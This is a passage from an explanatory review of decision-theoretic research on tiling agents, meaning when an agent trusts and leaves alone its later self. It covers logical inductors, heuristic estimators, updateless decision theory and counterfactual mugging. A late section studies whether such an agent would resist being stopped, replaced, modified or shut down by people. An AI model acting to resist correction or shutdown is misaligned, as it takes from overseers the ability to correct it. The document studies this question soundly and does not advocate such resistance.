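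A more serious limitation is that R's choices can't depend on what happens in the world or on the inductor's own prices. The agent has to be able to work them out beforehand. So it learns to prefer itself to programs it could simulate completely, whereas the Vingean principle is about programs it can't.

The assumption can also fail. Suppose an agent has two options, and the one it is correctly predicted to choose yields a reward of 0 while the other yields 1. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to choose either, it expects 1/2 from each particular option but 0 from whichever one it chooses, so it has a reason to become a different program. Even when rewards don't depend on such predictions, an agent gets little feedback about options it never takes, so it may stay badly mistaken about them. Rewriting its own program is usually one of those options.

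Forgetting causes a different problem. If a later self no longer remembers that R made some of the earlier choices, it will assume it made them itself. Its opinion is then about a past that didn't happen, so today's agent can't use that opinion.

The theorem avoids some hard questions by assuming that utility depends only on the agent's choices. The agent can then work out the utility of any other sequence of choices, but this assumption excludes cases where somebody predicts the agent and acts on the prediction. The 2025 theorems for updateless decision theory are meant to address those cases. Another approach could be for the agent to calculate the utility it should expect given that it makes certain choices. But a long sequence of unusual choices has a tiny probability, and dividing by that probability magnifies every error in the estimate.

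### Estimates that stay open to revision

Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu suggest another kind of reasoner, the *heuristic estimator*, in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. This hypothetical program estimates a quantity from arguments that fall short of proof, and changes its estimate when given a new argument.

Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2. About 7% of numbers near a million are prime. If we assume that n and n + 2 are prime independently of each other, both should be prime about 0.5% of the time. But n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd, which doubles the estimate. A similar argument about divisibility by 3 reduces it by a quarter. None of these steps proves how many twin primes there are, and each step can correct the one before it.

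The paper raises the possibility that an estimator of this kind could trust itself even though a proof system can't. By default, it would assume that its estimates aren't biased in any particular direction, and it would drop that assumption if given an argument against it. Löb's theorem isn't an immediate objection, because the estimator never treats its conclusions as certain. But nobody has yet found an estimator that has all the properties the paper requires and doesn't accept nonsensical arguments.

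In 2024 Christiano, Neyman, Xu and two colleagues developed the idea that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. They proposed, by analogy with the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, that its present estimate should equal its estimate of what it will estimate after seeing more arguments. Someone who expects to learn the truth and then believe the opposite can pass this test, so it is useful to also require that the estimator's errors be uncorrelated with its estimates. That person fails the second test because their later estimate will be too high whenever it is high.

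Both conditions are attractive, but it can be hard to tell whether a given estimator meets them. The 2024 paper therefore also considers a more concrete requirement, that the estimator's errors average out to zero over some range of problems. Even this was difficult to meet in the two estimation problems the paper examines.

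## When will an agent that maximises expected utility leave its later choices alone?

Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self. To make this precise, they split an agent into *agent-moments*, one for each decision it makes, and ask whether the earlier agent-moments would modify the later ones. A set of properties tiles if the earlier agent-moments wouldn't do so, even when the available modifications could remove those properties.

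They doubt that a desirable property can tile by itself. Suppose an agent keeps its habit of checking every pair because it wants to avoid losing $1,000. The habit will last only as long as that wish does, so anyone who argues that the habit tiles has to show that the wish tiles too.

### Why an agent might tie its own hands

In a problem called counterfactual mugging, an agent can distrust its later self even though neither self makes a mistake. Omega, a being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. The agent knows all this in advance.

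Before the toss, a policy of handing over the money is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. Once the coin has landed heads, handing over the money just loses $10. An agent that updates on what it sees will therefore refuse. Omega knows this, so the agent gets nothing after tails either. Before the toss, it would pay up to $45 for a device that forces its later self to hand over the money.

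The later self has the same goal as the earlier one and knows more. But Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't apply, because Omega's payment depends on how the agent responds to the evidence.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points to a related problem, Parfit's hitchhiker, in which survival is at stake. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. She can predict what he will do, and will take him to town only if he will pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, a traveller who updates has nothing to gain by paying. The driver foresees this and leaves him in the desert.

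The same thing can happen without a predictor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an equivalent card game. Alice's card is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. She then loses p² dollars, where p is Bob's probability that the card is high. If the card is low, showing it costs her nothing, so an Alice who updates on seeing her card will show it. But then Bob knows that any card she hides is high, so she loses $1 half the time, an average of 50 cents per game. If she never showed her card, Bob's probability would stay at 50% and she would lose only 25 cents per game.

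Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses the response that the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. After seeing heads, a UDT agent still calculates with the probabilities it had before the toss. Handing over the money is worth $45 by those probabilities, so the agent pays and doesn't need the device.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

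A policy specifies an action for every possible observation, where an observation includes whatever the agent remembers. The version called UDT 1.1 picks the policy π with the highest value of

E(u | my policy is π)

Here u is the agent's utility, and E is the expectation under its prior, the probabilities it has before observing anything.

To prove that UDT 1.1 tiles, Demski and colleagues give every self-modifying action a look-alike that appears the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron, the look-alike is pretending to solder. Given any policy that includes self-modification, they replace each modification with its look-alike and write the changed responses directly into the policy, repeating this until no modifications remain. The result is the *effective* policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

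The proof assumes fairness, meaning that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy is then as good as its effective policy, which the agent could have chosen in the first place. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

Under this assumption, an agent can be penalised for what it does, such as walking east, but not for how it is built, such as being written in C++. Every tiling theorem needs a similar assumption, because otherwise agents could be punished for staying as they are. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* gives the example of a "mind police" that destroys any agent it judges to be using a certain decision theory. An agent using that theory would have an excellent reason to switch if it could do so before the police arrived. The assumption also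 fails when an agent pays for its own electricity, because the agent then has a reason to adopt a program that makes the same choices with less computing.

Demski and colleagues don't find the theorem very satisfying, because one calculation chooses every response and so no part of the agent has to rely on another. This conflicts with the Vingean principle. *Embedded Agency* similarly argues that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, whereas a real agent has to be able to think of new ones.

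### Choosing one response at a time

UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, waits for an observation o and then picks the action a with the highest value of

E(u | I do a when I observe o)

It still uses the prior, but it doesn't choose its other responses at the same time. This is closer to what a real agent could do, but it can go wrong when the responses have to be coordinated.

Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it gives probability q to its other choice being red, and treats that choice as independent of this one, pressing red has an expected payoff of $5q and pressing green has an expected payoff of $10(1 − q), so red is better when q is greater than 2/3.

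At q = 0.9, for example, pressing red is worth an expected $4.50 and pressing green $1. An agent that reasons this way in both rounds presses red twice and gets $5. In the first round, it would rather press green and rewire itself to press green in the second, which pays $10. So UDT 1.0 doesn't trust itself here. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 would also press green twice if the rounds looked identical, since it would then be choosing a single response for both.

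Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases with a coordination assumption. They assume that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its actions, considered singly, also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. With the fairness assumption, this implies that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The agent's effective policy is as good as its actual one and contains no self-modifications, so each action in it looks at least as good as what the agent does. But the agent trusts itself here because they assume it believes its own decisions are good, which they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

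### Relying on a rule without knowing the result

Their third theorem tries to make the agent reason about how its later self decides. Suppose that the agent is considering an action m that would force its later self to do b in response to a certain observation. The theorem has five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification*: m changes one response, to an observation other than the present one, and b isn't itself a modification.
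- *Fine-grained fairness*: m is worth the same as its look-alike would be if the later self were going to do b anyway.
- *Faith in joint argmax*: some action now, together with "the later half of the best combination, whatever that is", is worth at least as much to the agent as the best combination it could name. (A combination is an action now and an action later, and "argmax" means the option that scores highest.)
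- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself is also the later half of the best combination.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure*: the agent is certain that its later self will take whichever action looks best by itself. It needn't know which action that is.

Let V(x, y) be the expected utility of doing x now on the supposition that the later self does y, where x is never a modification. The proof compares m with the agent's other options:

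1. By fine-grained fairness, m is worth V(look-alike of m, b).
2. This is no more than the highest value of V(x, b), because the look-alike is one of the possible x.
3. That is no more than the value of the best combination, the highest V(x, y) for any x and y.
4. By faith in joint argmax, that is no more than the highest value of V(x, "the later half of the best combination").
5. By action coordination, this equals the highest value of V(x, "whatever looks best later").
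6. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the later self will do that anyway, so the supposition adds nothing. What remains is the expected utility of the best x.

So m is worth no more than the best action that leaves the later self alone.

In the register task, suppose the modification m forces the later self to write 2 and 6, and the agent is 99% confident in this pair. The modification is then worth $9.80. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects at least $9.80 if its later self takes the later half of the best combination. It can conclude from the last two assumptions that its later self will do this without being modified. It therefore has no reason to modify itself, even though it doesn't know which numbers its later self will write.

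### Does the agent earn its self-trust?

Only step 4 goes from an action the agent can name to one it can't. The proof-based agent got stuck at a similar step, going from "my later self will have proved that the pair is right" to "the pair will be right". Löb's theorem doesn't rule out step 4, but an agent might still have good reason to reject it. If it thinks there is a 3% chance that its calculation will put a wrong pair first, leaving the choice open is worth $19.40 − $30 = −$10.60, and it will prefer to force 2 and 6.

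The assumption is reasonable for an agent with unlimited computing power, because the action with the highest expected utility has, by definition, the highest expected utility. But such an agent could also work out which action that was, so it wouldn't need to trust a later self it couldn't predict. An agent with limited power can know that 2 and 6 are worth $9.80 and still have doubts about an unfinished calculation. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and call this almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

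The assumption also allows the agent to overestimate its later choice, so the agent's confidence doesn't have to be justified. An agent that is sure its later self will earn $20 can satisfy all five assumptions even if that self will write 5 and 5.

The theorem therefore assumes most of the self-trust it seems to derive. Faith in joint argmax resembles what Dorst and colleagues call Value, the preference for letting an expert decide. They derived Value from total trust, a condition on the agent's beliefs, but faith in joint argmax does not yet have a comparable derivation. The theorem does show that confidence in a rule can be enough for an agent to leave its later choices alone, without predicting the result or having a separate reason to reject each modification.

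An earlier version of the theorem uses a simpler form of faith, but it assumes that learning one of the agent's responses never changes which other response is best. This excludes the button game altogether, because the best colour for each choice is whichever colour the other choice is. The main version excludes only agents to which red looks better when they consider each choice by itself.

### Continuing, stopping and being replaced

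In the register task, one can treat stopping as a modification that forces the later self to leave the registers alone. An agent that meets the five assumptions won't strictly prefer to stop, because its later self can leave the registers alone whenever that is best. If the agent expects $9.80 from a later self that is free to choose, it would pay up to $9.80 to keep anyone else from forcing that self to do nothing.

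As with total trust, the comparison covers only options the later self will still have, so the agent may do better to stop and let a more reliable colleague take over.

Replacing the whole program would usually change many responses at once, which the third theorem doesn't cover. The theorem for UDT 1.1 does, but it protects only the policy, not the program that carries it out. By the fairness assumption, a replacement with the same effective policy is exactly as good as the original, so the agent has no instrumental reason to prefer its own continuation. An agent with limited computing power may also expect more utility from a faster replacement than from its own later calculation, and its trust in joint argmax then gives it no reason to refuse the replacement.

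Demski and colleagues hope to eventually apply the same definition of trust between people and machines. A machine that trusted people in this sense would not prefer to interfere when they decided to modify it or shut it down. The current theorems don't show this, because they cover an agent whose later self follows the same decision theory.

### When the earlier self has barely begun to think

Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. In their model, every modification is certain to work, and what it changes can't depend on the current policy. They expect that future theorems can relax the limit of one changed response, but not entirely, because an agent that learns from experience can't find out in any finite time how well a permanent change to itself will turn out. The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. The self-referential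 probabilities of Christiano and his co-authors could supply these, but no program can compute them in general.

What a deterministic program does is a matter of logic, so if it doesn't follow policy π, the supposition "if my policy were π" is a contradiction. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the supposition then has probability zero, which leaves the expected utility of π undefined. Demski and colleagues avoid the problem when the agent doesn't yet know its own policy, since the supposition isn't a contradiction from its point of view, but they have no full account of how such an agent should reason.

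Their biggest worry about bounded agents is the prior. UDT does what the agent's earlier self would have wanted, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. Before calculating anything, the register agent might have been 99.9% confident in 5 and 5, and it would be foolish to act on that opinion after multiplying them.

A variant of counterfactual mugging suggests how UDT might drop a bad early opinion. Omega uses a biased coin, and every bias is equally likely at the start. The agent sees some practice tosses first. In version A, after tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done given the practice tosses it actually saw. If h is the chance of heads given those tosses, a policy of paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, which is positive when h is below 10/11. After eight heads in a row, h is 9/10 and the agent should pay, but after ten, h is 11/12 and it should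 refuse.

In version B, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total chance of handing over the $10, across every series of practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay no matter what the tosses show. So UDT ignores evidence only when its response to that evidence would affect what happens in cases where the evidence is different, and otherwise behaves as if it had updated.

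Demski and colleagues would like a bounded agent to treat the results of its own thinking in the same way, and so to ignore its first guesses unless it has a reason not to. This requires something that counts as an observation when the agent has only been thinking. They suggest using the agent's complete list of beliefs, but a logical inductor can't assign a probability to this list at the time because the list is too long.

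Sam Eisenstat's proposed repair requires each day's price for a sentence to equal the average of its possible prices the next day, weighted by how likely each list of prices is. The inductor's changes of mind then count as ordinary updating. But an inductor can also satisfy this condition by being certain that its prices will never change, in which case it has given probability zero to every change that actually occurs. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would allow a tiling theorem for bounded agents. One is that an agent that believes a general claim must also believe every instance of it, even an instance too long for it to have considered.

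### Later work and a dispute about priorities

In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski calls the follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treat self-modification as a separate class of actions with known effects. In the new paper, the agent believes that every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its circuits by walking too near a furnace as well as by soldering. According to Demski's writing notes (2025), the paper grew out of Garrabrant's suggestion that communication between instances of UDT could improve the theorems.

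*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an undated note on the personal website of Ed, a PhD student in mathematics, tries to weaken the assumption of faith in joint argmax. If the agent undervalues its later self's unnamed choice by at most $1, and the other assumptions hold exactly, no modification will seem to it more than $1 better than leaving that choice alone. This follows from the chain of inequalities, because the steps after the fourth are equalities and don't enlarge the error.

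The note also argues that an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly can learn to value its later choices with an average error that shrinks to zero. This requires either extra assumptions about how its responses at different moments are related or a commitment to keep trying every combination of actions, though less and less often. Such experiments would be expensive in the register task, where each wrong pair costs $1,000. The agent also can't use them to learn about switching itself off for good, because it can try that only once. The note acknowledges that an agent that makes only one decision can't learn this way.

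People also disagree about whether full self-modification is worth studying. One alternative is to fix the agent's top level, as Milawa does, and let everything below it become as capable as possible. It might be easier to show that such an agent keeps its desirable properties. Demski replies that if designers don't know what algorithms the agent will learn, they can't rule out that it will contain smaller agents with their own views about self-improvement. Showing what the system would eventually settle on isn't enough either, because interesting learning systems take too long to get there.

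He has nevertheless lost interest in agents that require proof. He thinks that results about expected utility can be strong enough, and that they rely on solutions that look less suspicious. The 2025 theorems support him only partly. They avoid the Löbian obstacle, but the agent's faith in its unseen choice largely replaces the soundness schema.

Demski has since given less priority to perfecting decision theory, according to *Abram Demski*, his profile at the research mentoring programme MATS. He now studies agents that do update, modelled as logical inductors, and asks when one should trust another. One inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents AI progress. Agents that update want to bind their later selves in counterfactual mugging, so a tiling theorem for them would have to exclude such problems.
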